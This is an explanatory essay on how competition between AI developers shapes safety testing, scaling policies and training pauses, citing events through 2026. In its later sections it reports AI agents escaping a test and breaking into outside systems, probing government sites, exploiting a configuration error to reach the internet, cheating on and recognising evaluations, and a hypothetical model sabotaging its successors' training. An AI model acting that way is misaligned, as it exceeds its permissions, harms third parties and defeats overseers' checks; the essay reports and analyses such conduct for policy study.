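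The draft offers some evidence that competition was responsible. In industries where imports from China grew faster, companies cut their publications and research spending but obtained more patents. Once Arora and colleagues allowed for Chinese imports, they found no downward trend in publications within firms. Because competition can increase patents while shortening research horizons, the British study by Aghion and colleagues, which measured innovation by patents, could miss this effect.

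Companies whose range of products narrowed cut their publications more than others did. Basic research has unpredictable results, and a company that makes many things is more likely to have a use for them. But competition may have led companies to concentrate on what they did best, so the effects of competition and narrower product ranges are hard to separate. Pressure from stock markets for quick returns explains less, at least in Europe, where publications fell at about the same rate in private companies as in listed ones.

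Arora and colleagues describe these findings as associations. The decline began before China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001, so Chinese imports can explain only part of it. Universities and start-ups may also have taken over some of the work and done it more efficiently. That would be less reassuring for AI safety, because outside researchers usually can't study a developer's unreleased models and have far less computing power.

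### From research laboratories to products

In the 2010s, technology companies built AI laboratories that looked rather like Bell Labs. Facebook, now Meta, opened one called FAIR in 2013 under Yann LeCun, who had worked at Bell Labs. Google bought DeepMind in 2014 and covered its large losses for years, mainly with money from search advertising. OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit and promised to encourage its researchers to publish. In 2017 Google researchers published the transformer, the design OpenAI later used for its GPT models.

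A Chinese-language essay in Caixin (2019) expressed doubt that hiring machine-learning experts would bring back the great age of corporate research. According to the essay, quick gains such as better advertising might hide the problem for a while, but profit-seeking companies would still find it hard to manage long-term research.

In 2019 OpenAI created a for-profit arm and took a $1 billion investment from Microsoft, because it needed far more money for computing than donors would give. Rising costs therefore pushed it towards products before any rival had a popular chatbot. Competition may still have played a part, since OpenAI trained ever larger models partly to keep them among the most capable.

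Google changed quickly after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. It had held back its existing chatbot, LaMDA, from general release, but less than ten weeks after ChatGPT appeared, it announced a public one called Bard. The Washington Post later reported that in February 2023 Jeff Dean, then Google's head of AI, told researchers that the company would share their papers only after turning the findings into products. In April, Google merged its two main AI laboratories.

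Google's technology can't have changed much in ten weeks, so news from outside must have prompted the decision. But Google learned from ChatGPT's success both that it had a dangerous rival and that millions of people wanted to use a chatbot. A monopolist with no fear of being overtaken might also have hurried to sell such a popular product. The new limits on publishing are better evidence of a contest incentive, because secrecy keeps rivals from catching up but does nothing to satisfy customers.

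OpenAI left GPT-4's size, training data and training method out of its technical report in March 2023, citing competition and safety. Meta, by contrast, let people download its models for a time. By 2025 it had set up a new group to pursue superintelligence, and that October it cut about 600 jobs in its AI division, including some at FAIR. LeCun left soon afterwards to start a company devoted to longer-range research.

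The test that Arora and colleagues applied to corporate science gives mixed results here. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind was holding back "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months. Those papers are the most useful to rivals, so the delay suggests secrecy more than a retreat from long-term research. DeepMind also kept working on biology, and two of its scientists shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for predicting protein structures. Google could afford this research partly because it still dominated search, much as AT&T had dominated telephones. The cuts at FAIR look more like a shift towards shorter projects.

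OpenAI also ended a long-term safety project early. In July 2023 the company announced a team to solve the main technical problems of controlling superintelligent AI within four years, and promised it 20 percent of the computing power the company had secured by then. OpenAI dissolved the team ten months later, after both its leaders had resigned. One of them, Jan Leike, wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Fortune reported that the team never received the promised computing power. Some of the research continued, as OpenAI said it would spread the work across its other research teams and Leike took up similar work at Anthropic.

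### Investors and share listings

Developers compete for capital as well as for customers, and they sometimes raise money by describing the race as nearly over. In 2023 TechCrunch reported on a pitch to investors in which Anthropic predicted that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would get too far ahead for anyone to catch. An investor who believes this can accept years of losses and still want the company to move as fast as possible, because the losses are worth funding only if the company stays among the leaders.

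Funding rounds can also bring deadlines. Investors who put $6.6 billion into OpenAI in October 2024 could reportedly ask for their money back if it failed to change its corporate structure within two years. SoftBank set a similar condition in 2025, with a year-end deadline. These conditions concerned OpenAI's legal structure rather than when it released models, so they are only indirect evidence of pressure on testing.

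By September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to list their shares at valuations of several trillion dollars. In *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox*, Mills (2026) reported that they were under pressure to keep producing better models to justify those valuations. Goldman Sachs expected companies to spend more than $7 trillion on expanding AI over five years. Mills notes that to profit from such spending, the leading laboratories would have to outpace one another and keep customers from moving to cheaper open-weight models. Souder and Bromiley found that falling short of aspirations shortens horizons, and valuations this large make it easier for even the leader to fall short.

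Earlier stock market listings give some reason for concern. The American Marketing Association's *A New Study Analyzes the Language Used by Top Management Teams* (2024) says that companies often make short-sighted cuts to marketing before going public. It also cites a survey in which managers facing a 15 percent fall in revenue cut long-term growth investments by 17 percent on average. This cut is only slightly larger than the fall in revenue, so it could reflect a shortage of money as easily as a short horizon.

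A stock market listing can also make it easier for a company to wait. When Anthropic announced its six-week delay, it already had the money from its share sale and no longer needed to impress prospective investors. But listed companies must still report results every quarter, and their shareholders can compare them with rivals and move their money on any trading day.

### Paying executives to look further ahead

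If managers plan less far ahead than shareholders would like, paying them for long-term results might help. This is hard to test by comparing companies that do so with companies that don't, because a successful company can more easily afford both generous long-term pay and long projects.

Flammer and Bansal (2017), in *Does a Long-Term Orientation Create Value?*, avoided the problem by comparing companies where votes were close. They collected 808 shareholder proposals for long-term executive pay that came to a vote at American companies between 1997 and 2012. A company where 50.1 percent of the votes favour a proposal is probably much like one where 49.9 percent do, but only the first proposal passes. Whether a proposal passes is almost random when the vote is this close. In February 2005, for example, shareholders of Lucent, which then owned Bell Labs, approved such a proposal with 50.1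 percent of the vote.

This reasoning would fail if managers could push close votes to the side they preferred. Votes would then bunch on one side of the threshold, but Flammer and Bansal found no bunching. Companies just above and just below the threshold also had similar size, profits, research spending and executive pay before the vote.

Passing a proposal raised a company's share price by about 1.1 percent on the day of the vote, after allowing for market movements. Profits dipped slightly at first, possibly by chance, and the return on assets was 0.9 percentage points higher two to four years later. Research and development spending rose by about 0.4 percent of assets, or roughly a tenth of its average level. Companies also obtained more patents in fields new to them, and a larger share of their patents were either great successes or failures.

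Boards did not have to obey the votes, so the effect of actually changing executives' pay may be larger. But only 65 votes fell within five percentage points of the threshold, which leaves the size of the effects uncertain.

Souder and Bromiley had found that stock-based pay went with shorter-lived assets, which seems to contradict Flammer and Bansal's result. The most likely explanation is that executives can sell some shares and options quickly, so they gain from a quick rise in the share price. The proposals that Flammer and Bansal studied favoured shares and options that executives had to hold for longer, or payments for meeting long-term goals. The two papers also measured different investments, and a company can spend more on research without buying longer-lasting machines.

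The design supports a causal conclusion about large listed companies with active shareholders, but applying it to AI developers requires several further inferences. Shareholders gain from most corporate research, whereas much of the benefit of AI safety goes to other people. In Project Syndicate, the law professor Mark Roe argues that companies pollute because the harm falls on others, not because they are short-sighted. An executive with a 20-year horizon and a large shareholding would have the same reason to impose a risk on outsiders. They might also care more about winning the AI race if the winner can expect decades of profit. The preference for riskier projects that helped other companies innovate could be dangerous in an AI laboratory.

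Pay could reward safety more directly if executives lost part of it when a model they had released caused serious harm years later. After the financial crisis, British regulators similarly required banks to be able to reclaim senior staff's bonuses for at least seven years. This approach would work less well against a catastrophe large enough to make the bonus worthless.

Changing executives' pay also leaves their rivals in place. In the earlier example, tests that cost 30 bring a benefit of 100 in three years. Suppose long-term pay lowers an executive's discount rate from 50 to 10 percent. With no close rival, the present value of the benefit rises from 22 to 74, and the tests become worthwhile. With a 50 percent yearly hazard of being overtaken, it rises only from 5 to 17, which is still less than the tests cost, so the executive skips them.

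## What safety policies say about rivals

A developer that expects to cut corners under pressure can try to stop itself by publicly promising not to. The promise changes the later decision only if breaking it would hurt the developer more than keeping it. In the earlier example, an executive who faces a 50 percent yearly hazard of being overtaken skips tests that cost 30, because their benefit is worth only 17 today. If skipping them also broke a public promise, and the company lost more than 13 from the damage to trust, the executive would run the tests.

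Competition makes such a promise harder to keep because the developer loses more by waiting. If the tests came with a long pause and meant a loss of 120 instead of 30, the penalty for breaking the promise would have to exceed 103. Competition also shortens the developer's planning horizon, which is the problem the promise was meant to correct. This weakens the penalty, because lost trust does most of its damage later, when staff leave or regulators stop believing the company. A loss of 40 that comes in three years counts as 30 today for a patient developer with no close rival, but as only 7 for one that expects to be overtaken.

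A company can also rewrite its policy. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a designated safety officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the board. The company must publish a new version by the day it takes effect, whereas Japan had to give two years' notice before leaving the naval treaty.

### How Anthropic's promise changed

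Anthropic published the first *Responsible Scaling Policy* in September 2023. It matched levels of capability with sets of safeguards, called AI Safety Levels, and committed Anthropic to pause training or delay release whenever it could not provide the safeguards its models required.

According to GovAI, the 2023 version of Anthropic's safety policy already allowed the company to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being close to causing a global catastrophe that AI could help prevent. The second version, in October 2024, made this exception much broader. If another developer passed one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent safeguards, or was about to, Anthropic might lower its own safeguards. It would then acknowledge how dangerous AI systems, including its own, had become and press the American government to regulate.

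In announcing version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) credited the promise with pushing the company to build filters that block help with chemical and biological weapons. The company activated the third safety level, which includes these filters, in May 2025. The higher levels looked far more demanding. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, said that Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance of reaching the next thresholds within two years. He saw no way to protect the models against state-backed attackers by then without slowing development drastically, perhaps for years.

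Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, released in February 2026, dropped the promise to pause. Anthropic kept its existing safeguards but divided future ones into those it plans to adopt regardless of what its rivals do and those it recommends for the whole industry. It moved protection against theft by state-level attackers to the industry-wide recommendations.

GovAI points out that Anthropic used to start from strong safeguards and could lower them if rivals were careless. Now it starts from weaker ones and promises to strengthen them only if rivals do so or it has a clear lead. The change matters most when Anthropic can't tell what its rivals are doing, which is most of the time. That uncertainty used to leave the promise to pause in place, but now it usually leaves no promise to delay.

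### The commitments in Appendix A

The newest version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), took effect in July. Its Appendix A, "Commitments Related to Competitors", contains the same three commitments that depend on what competitors do as *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026).

| Condition | What Anthropic promises | Will it delay? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic has a "highly capable" model or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor soon will | To require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Yes, until it has the argument or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
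| Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or soon to have one, can make a strong argument that the risk is contained | To match or exceed those competitors' overall reduction of risk | Yes, until it has done so |
| A competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it | Not necessarily |

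Anthropic does not promise to delay if it is level with or behind a careless rival. Since April 2026, it has said that it "would strongly consider" pausing in such cases. Anthropic described that addition as a clarification, since the company had always been free to pause.

Anthropic publishes Risk Reports every three to six months. If it goes ahead with a dangerous model partly because rivals would impose similar risks anyway, it must still use the report to compare its models and safeguards with theirs and describe what it has done to encourage regulation. If that argument plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Trust must both approve the report. These duties make going ahead more awkward but don't require Anthropic to wait.

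The second commitment is easy to escape because it applies only if every relevant competitor provides strong evidence of safety. If there are four such competitors, and each independently has an 80 percent chance of doing so, the chance that all four do is 41 percent. The commitment also fails when nobody can contain a risk, because no competitor can then make a strong argument for safety and Anthropic has no standard to match. In that case, Anthropic would have to wait only if it had a clear lead.

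Read literally, though, the first commitment could help rivals stop together. Suppose two developers that have adopted the same terms are level, and both expect to build a highly capable model soon. Neither has to delay while they remain level. If one stops and can prove that it will stay stopped, the other has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, so it counts as the leader and must delay until it can contain the risk. One verified pause could lead to a second, as in Fudenberg and Koh's models, but a third developer that kept going would release both from the commitment to delay.

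### When the commitments start to apply

A model is "highly capable" if it crosses Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research. Under version 3.4 of its policy, that happens if Anthropic's models become able to replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if automation doubles the pace of AI progress and seems likely to speed it up further. Doubling the pace means making two years' progress in one, so if effective computing power (which combines more computing with better methods) normally grows ninefold in a year, it would grow 81-fold.

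In November 2026 Anthropic told prospective investors that it had met this threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the company based this decision on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. A day earlier, it had judged that its newest released model did not meet the threshold. Anthropic said it was still evaluating the implications.

This probably satisfies the first half of the leader's condition, which covers models Anthropic is about to develop. The second half looks much harder to satisfy, because Anthropic would need clear evidence that neither OpenAI nor anyone else will soon have a comparable model, and it can't see their unreleased work. For the second commitment to apply, Anthropic would also need strong evidence of its rivals' safety. The threshold that was supposed to call for the greatest care may therefore have been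 reached without obliging Anthropic to delay anything.

### The collective-action argument

Anthropic's main reason for the change is that total risk depends on what all developers do. It argues that if a careful developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* notes that the heads of both Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that no company could slow down alone without help from regulators.

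In Gan's model, a single lab that slows down still lowers the risk, so this argument doesn't show that slowing down unilaterally is useless. But the labs in that model are all equally careful. If the lab that slows down is much more careful than the rest, the risk falls less and could even rise. The argument therefore depends on Anthropic being safer than its rivals, which Anthropic is poorly placed to judge. Any developer that believes it is safer than its rivals can use the same reasoning to keep going.

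Karnofsky adds that a unilateral pause might not persuade anyone else, and thinks some companies close behind the frontier would treat it as an opportunity. The evidence of danger may also be too weak to convince governments. Anthropic's announcement describes a "zone of ambiguity" in biology, where its models pass most of the quick tests, so the company can no longer argue that the risk is low but can't show that it is high either. A long laboratory trial didn't settle the matter, partly because more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish.

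That is a good reason not to rely on a pause to warn others, but a weaker reason to give up pausing as a precaution, because a developer that stops to fix a dangerous model reduces the danger from that model even if no one else is convinced.

### A broken promise?

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi makes the harshest criticism, that Anthropic benefited from promising to pause and dropped the promise before it required any sacrifice. People chose to work for the company or support it partly because they believed it would pause. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, recalled Anthropic employees saying more than a dozen times that the policy bound them to the mast. When a critic complained that the conditions for a pause were unclear, the Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger replied that they were "very clear".

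thezvi doesn't think Anthropic should have kept an unworkable promise, and gives it credit for saying so in advance. The complaint is about what comes next. Other companies and governments will find it harder to coordinate with a developer whose commitments last only as long as it agrees with them. On this view the new policy is, as thezvi put it, "a plan of action, not a set of commitments".

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, denied that the company had made a U-turn. Karnofsky said that Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise the policy, and that the policy had never been meant to bring about a voluntary pause, but he accepted that Anthropic was responsible for giving a stronger impression. Another employee, Drake Thomas, went further. He said that the early text and many employees' statements had made the commitments look much more ironclad than they proved, and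 that this reflected "pretty poor judgement".

The history fits both accounts. Anthropic kept its promise when this meant building filters and improving security at a reasonable cost, and withdrew it when keeping it might have meant years of delay, as one would expect of a company whose planning horizon shortens under competition. But Anthropic withdrew the promise openly, before it had a model that required the choice, and accepted the bad publicity immediately. A company interested only in appearances could have waited and invoked the exception for careless rivals.

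thezvi offered a test, promising to admit being wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period at a significant cost. The delay of at least six weeks that Anthropic later announced is a candidate, though the company could easily afford it by then.

GovAI's writers were critical at first but became more favourable. If Anthropic couldn't provide the safeguards in time, they write, it would have had three choices. It could pause and fall behind. It could keep the promise on paper and use the exception, which would tempt it to argue that its own contribution to the risk was small. Or it could drop the promise openly and publish more about its risks, which is the option they prefer. They were less troubled than other critics by the loss of the promise, partly because they had already thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause.

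They still think the change makes Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, and they worry that other companies will copy the weaker promises without the new reports. They think Anthropic could have promised minimum staffing or funding for its safety goals. Such a promise would be useful for long-term work because the company could keep it while still competing. They also argue that a company that blames a collective-action problem should push harder for regulation. Amodei has since proposed principles for AI legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026).

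### Judging one's own position

Anthropic decides for itself whether it has a significant lead and whether its rivals' safety arguments are strong. Admitting to a large lead could oblige it to wait, so it could be tempted to underplay its lead, much as Karnofsky saw pressure to underplay capabilities. Anthropic also has a reason to claim a lead, because customers and investors like to hear that a company is ahead. But a company can advertise the best product on the market and still truthfully say that it doesn't know what its rivals are about to release.

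Outsiders can check part of this. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. According to Zinner, METR calculated from Anthropic's private figures that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97, just short of the required 2. The margin is so small that the answer depends on who is judging and how, though most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that the threshold had not been crossed.

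METR was examining Anthropic's own progress. To check whether one developer is ahead of its competitors, an evaluator would need similar access to several of them, and those developers would have to trust it not to pass on what it learned. Anthropic requires an outside review only when a Risk Report covers a highly capable model and the public version omits information readers would need to judge the risk, although the Trust can also ask for one.

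### Goals that don't bind

The target dates in Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* replace part of the old pressure, but the company doesn't have to stop anything if it misses one. Anthropic says it will grade its own progress openly and try not to weaken a goal simply because it can't reach it. It acknowledges that such work "can be at cross-purposes with immediate competitive and commercial priorities".

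In February 2026, Anthropic gave itself until 1 January 2027 to build an internal system that could find ways round its filters at least as well as the outsiders it pays to look for them. It had "moderate confidence" that it would succeed. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that the company finished on 6 October, almost three months early, after comparing the system with the results of outside searches between April and September.

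This shows that a company can finish difficult work even when missing the goal carries no penalty. But Anthropic chose the goal and graded the result itself, and meeting the goal didn't require it to hold back a model. A better test of the *Roadmap* would be a goal that Anthropic could meet on time only by delaying a release. Anthropic also set the goal little more than ten months before the deadline, so its success is little evidence about work that takes three years.

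### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious" project came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. OpenAI suggested that a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

Anthropic's strongest promise applies when it is ahead of its rivals, while the one in OpenAI's Charter applies when OpenAI is behind. OpenAI's is more ambitious, because a follower that kept it would remove much of the leader's reason to hurry. But OpenAI would first have to conclude that a rival was going to win and deserved to, which close competitors rarely conclude about each other. The Charter was still on OpenAI's website in 2025, and the company had never publicly invoked the promise by then.

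Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's leadership decides whether safeguards are good enough, and a board committee oversees those decisions. In April 2025, OpenAI added that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risks had changed and that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also announce the adjustment and keep its safeguards more protective than its rival's. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism.

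These conditions are stricter than those in Anthropic's 2024 exception, and they begin with a release, which outsiders can see. Their weakness is that each developer may apply them separately. Five developers might each lower their safeguards after the same careless release, each adding one percentage point to the chance of severe harm. Each could call its own contribution too small to matter, but together they would add about five points.

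The *Preparedness Framework* was still in effect in 2026. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document for Californian and European legal requirements, says the company will "continue to use and evolve" the older framework, which leaves OpenAI free to change the clause about rivals.

Google DeepMind introduced its *Frontier Safety Framework* in 2024. In the February 2025 version, it presented its safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry and said that its own adoption of them might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. This condition came a year before Anthropic's rewrite and caused much less controversy, perhaps because fewer people had believed that Google DeepMind would pause. The company revised the framework again in September 2025.

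### One unsolved risk under each policy

Suppose a developer has a highly capable model that might secretly sabotage the training of its successors. The developer needs nine months to find a reliable fix, and its one close rival ignores the problem. The table shows what each policy would require if the developer is six months ahead, level or behind.

| Policy | Six months ahead | Level | Behind |
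|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | Pause | Pause, except in an extreme emergency | Pause, except in an extreme emergency |
| Anthropic, 2024 | Pause | May lower its safeguards | May lower its safeguards |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Delay while the lead is significant | No promised delay | No promised delay |
| OpenAI's Charter, 2018 | No promise | No promise | No promise, because the leader is careless |
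| OpenAI, April 2025 | Full safeguards | May adjust once the rival has released its model | May adjust once the rival has released its model |
| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Safeguards may depend on others | Safeguards may depend on others | Safeguards may depend on others |

Several of these answers would change if the rival were careful. If the rival had already found a fix, Anthropic would have to match its level of safety before going ahead, whether Anthropic was even with the rival or behind. OpenAI would have no grounds to adjust its requirements. If OpenAI was behind and the rival was close to AGI, then under its Charter, OpenAI would stop competing with the rival and help it.

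If the rival is careless, Anthropic's current promise would expire before the nine months of work were done. A six-month lead would last at most six months if the rival kept its pace, and only three if the rival doubled it. The developer would then have lost its lead, with months of work left and no promise to finish it first. Planners could foresee this and might choose a weaker fix that takes five months over a reliable one that takes nine, because the promise would last long enough to complete only the weaker one.

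## Testing time, delays and pauses at AI developers

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023. It spent about six months of that time testing the model and making it safer, with help from more than 50 outside experts. For roughly half of that period, ChatGPT did not exist yet and Google had not begun to hurry. OpenAI didn't fully control the date, because its partner Microsoft put an early version of GPT-4 into Bing five weeks before the official release.

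OpenAI spent much less time testing later models. The Washington Post reported that OpenAI fit its safety team's tests of GPT-4o, released in May 2024, into one week, and invited staff to a launch party before it knew whether the model was safe. OpenAI denied cutting corners. Within days of the release, Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, responded to Jan Leike's criticisms in a statement that Neowin's *Sam Altman and Greg Brockman issue response to Jan Leike's safety concerns* reproduces. They wrote that they were not sure when OpenAI would reach its safety bar for future releases, and that "it's ok if that pushes out release timelines".

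In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving its staff and outside testers days to evaluate its newest models, down from months. Some testers had less than a week with o3, a model trained to reason at length before answering. People familiar with the tests blamed competition. One person who had tested GPT-4 said that some of its dangerous abilities were discovered only two months into testing. OpenAI replied that automated tests had made its process more efficient.

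Testers were still complaining in July 2026, when some told Axios that developers were giving them far less time than before, in some cases days instead of weeks (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*).

Testing time has probably fallen less than the drop from months to days suggests. GPT-4's six months include OpenAI's own work on the model, whereas many of the later complaints come from outside testers, who usually start last. Testers of the same model can also get different amounts of time. METR, for example, had about three weeks with early versions of o3. But OpenAI gave its own safety team only one week to test GPT-4o, so internal testers also had less time.

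### Other reasons for shorter tests

Developers now release models every few weeks, and a small update needs less testing than a large one. Suppose a developer used to release one model a year after 26 weeks of tests, and now releases ten smaller updates a year, each after one week of tests. Testing time per model has fallen by 96 percent, but testing time per year has fallen only from 26 weeks to 10. If automation lets testers do 2.6 times as much in a week, the developer does as much testing per year as before.

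Ten one-week tests may still miss more than a single longer test would, because a flaw that takes two months to find, like those in GPT-4, would escape all ten unless each test continued where the previous one stopped. Automation helps most with questions that testers already know how to ask. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that models increasingly cheat on evaluations and learn to recognise them, which makes a quick automatic result harder to trust. Developers release often partly because their rivals do, so frequent releases aren't really an alternative explanation to competition.

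Rising costs explain why testers get less done, but they don't explain why testers get fewer days. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios that a harder test of hacking ability would need unpublished software flaws, at $50,000 to $100,000 each. A test with 20 of them would cost $1 million to $2 million, which a leading developer could easily afford but is a lot for a small evaluator. Testers also often share one connection to a model, with a cap on usage. Raising the cap would let them do more in the same week without delaying the release, so competition over release dates can't fully explain the cap. Chan thinks testers get both short windows and limited access because companies give access voluntarily and testers have to stay on their good side.

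Developers also expect advanced AI sooner than they did in 2022, but this should do little to reduce the value of testing before a release, because tests that catch a flaw before customers encounter it bring their benefit in about three months. In the example from the beginning, a 50 percent yearly hazard cut the value of a benefit due in three years from 74 to 17. The same hazard cuts the value of a benefit due in three months only from 98 to 86.

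The same calculation applies to the fear of being overtaken, so a shrinking testing window is weaker evidence of a short planning horizon than it seems. The contest incentive can lead a developer that cares a good deal about what happens in three months to release at once, because each week of waiting raises the risk that a rival will overtake it. A shorter planning horizon would first affect safety research that takes years.

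The window before release is also becoming a worse measure of how much a developer tests. Marius Hobbhahn, head of the evaluation company Apollo Research, argues that a misaligned model can do harm during training or internal tests, long before outsiders can use it. Altman made a similar point in September 2026, according to Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*. OpenAI now writes a "safety case", an explicit argument that a step is safe, before any training run that it expects to make a model much more capable. A developer that moves its tests earlier could shorten the window before release while testing more overall.

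### Models held back before the pauses

Developers have delayed models for safety since at least 2019. In February of that year OpenAI announced GPT-2, a text generator, and withheld the full version because people might use it to produce fake news or spam. It released larger versions in stages, ending with the full version in November, after finding no strong evidence of misuse. By then other researchers had built and published a similar model, so waiting longer would have done little to prevent misuse.

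In July 2025 Sam Altman postponed the release of an OpenAI open-weight model for more safety tests, explaining that the company couldn't take the weights back once they were out. OpenAI released the model in August. When a release is hard to reverse, a developer has a reason to test more before release, whatever its planning horizon.

The delay that set Anthropic back the most came in 2026, when it held back Mythos, a model unusually good at finding security flaws, from February to June. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* quotes Amodei's later estimate that this probably gave up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". Under Anthropic's safety policy, having such a lead is a condition for waiting, and Anthropic had one.

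### What OpenAI and Anthropic stopped in 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a test and broken into other companies' systems, including those of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, the company immediately stopped using its frontier models in research whenever they could run code or reach the internet, then reviewed the projects one by one to decide which could resume. It also paused reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns by trial and error, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and held back its largest planned run for longer.

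OpenAI says this brought "great cost and delays" to its frontier research. Brockman said in Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover* that the company had paused a quarter of its production engineering projects so the engineers could work on security. Work on customer products and other research continued, according to Fortune (2026).

A second reason for caution was Astra, a model OpenAI had not yet released. On 7 August the company announced that it couldn't rule out that Astra had reached the "critical" level of hacking ability in its Preparedness Framework. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the framework required OpenAI to slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards. OpenAI restarted the large training run on 28 August, more than five weeks after disclosing the breach. On 1 September, its *Path to Astra*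 (2026) concluded that Astra had reached the critical level and that its safeguards were now good enough for release. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, 27 days after the first warning. Here a written policy changed a developer's behavior, although OpenAI itself judged when its safeguards were sufficient.

The delay may have been productive because OpenAI could draw on existing safety work. In a test modelled on the breach, its earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol targeted the surrounding security systems in 56 percent of runs, while Astra never did. OpenAI attributes Astra's better behaviour to several long-running alignment projects. If that is right, a few weeks were enough to apply and check work that had begun much earlier, and a developer without such projects would gain less from a pause of the same length.

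OpenAI decided on 25 September to halt training again, hours after disclosing that its agents had gone beyond their instructions while searching federal websites (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). The company later attributed the halt instead to a research model that had used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet (The Straits Times, 2026, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*). OpenAI then set teams of agents to break out of its research environments, fixed the flaws they found and resumed training on 1 October.

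The length of the September pause is unclear. ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* repeats OpenAI's figure of 11 days, which would put the start on 20 September. If the broad halt began only with the decision on 25 September, it lasted six days. OpenAI may have stopped some work at once and the rest later. In *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, OpenAI said the pause had a real competitive cost.

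Anthropic had paused some of its own training over the summer after similar incidents. By 1 September it had resumed most of that work, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026).

The delay that Anthropic announced on 30 November affects pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from an enormous amount of text and other data. Anthropic moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights from theft. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that no particular incident prompted the decision, and that Anthropic will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied by January.

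For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic also will not use it to help develop more capable models, though safety research is exempt. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Anthropic has put new frontier releases on hold until it gets better at detecting misuse.

Amodei called six weeks "substantial" because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks is nearly half of a three-month lead. At the roughly doubled pace that METR found, a complete six-week stop would also give up as much progress as a three-month stop would have a year earlier. The real loss is smaller, since Anthropic can keep improving its existing models and preparing the next run while it waits.

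### Asking everyone to slow down

In June, before the breach, Anthropic argued that the world should have the option to slow or pause frontier development, Quartz reported. It said one laboratory pausing alone would only change who leads, and that several developers in several countries would have to stop under the same conditions and be able to check on one another. Anthropic expected this to be harder than arms control, because a training run is easier to hide than a missile silo.

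More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a petition published on 28 July, a week after OpenAI disclosed the breach. The signatories wanted the American government to help develop the tools for slowing automated AI research, but they did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford, a policy analyst who had spoken to many of them, told Nolan (2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*) that they were not seeking a pause.

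OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by thezvi, reproduces an early count of the signatures, compared with staff numbers from LinkedIn.

| Company | Signatures | Share of staff |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 3.3% |
| Google and Google DeepMind | 199 | 1.9% |

The shares understate support among the people with the most influence over release decisions, because the organisers seem to have focused on senior staff. The signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, but xAI was absent from the list. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which expects superintelligence to be catastrophic by default, thought the wording was much too gentle. thezvi defended it as the strongest text that so many people would sign.

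Amodei went further on 12 September in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which asked developers to slow down now. The essay gives two reasons: the breach, and a sharp acceleration in AI development since about the summer, caused mainly by AI's growing role in building its successors. It says Amodei saw little sense in a widely signed 2023 call for a pause because models then couldn't act coherently as agents or deceive anyone in a significant way. Researchers would therefore have had little to study during a pause, whereas the essay says current models give them plenty.

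Under this argument, the value of a delay depends on when it happens. Developers can learn more about alignment from a month with a model that sometimes attacks its own test environment than from a month with a model too weak to try. But they should learn even more from next year's models, so a developer could use the same reasoning to put off slowing down every year. Amodei avoids this problem by claiming that critical capabilities are now close, so the case for pacing depends on how reliable that forecast is.

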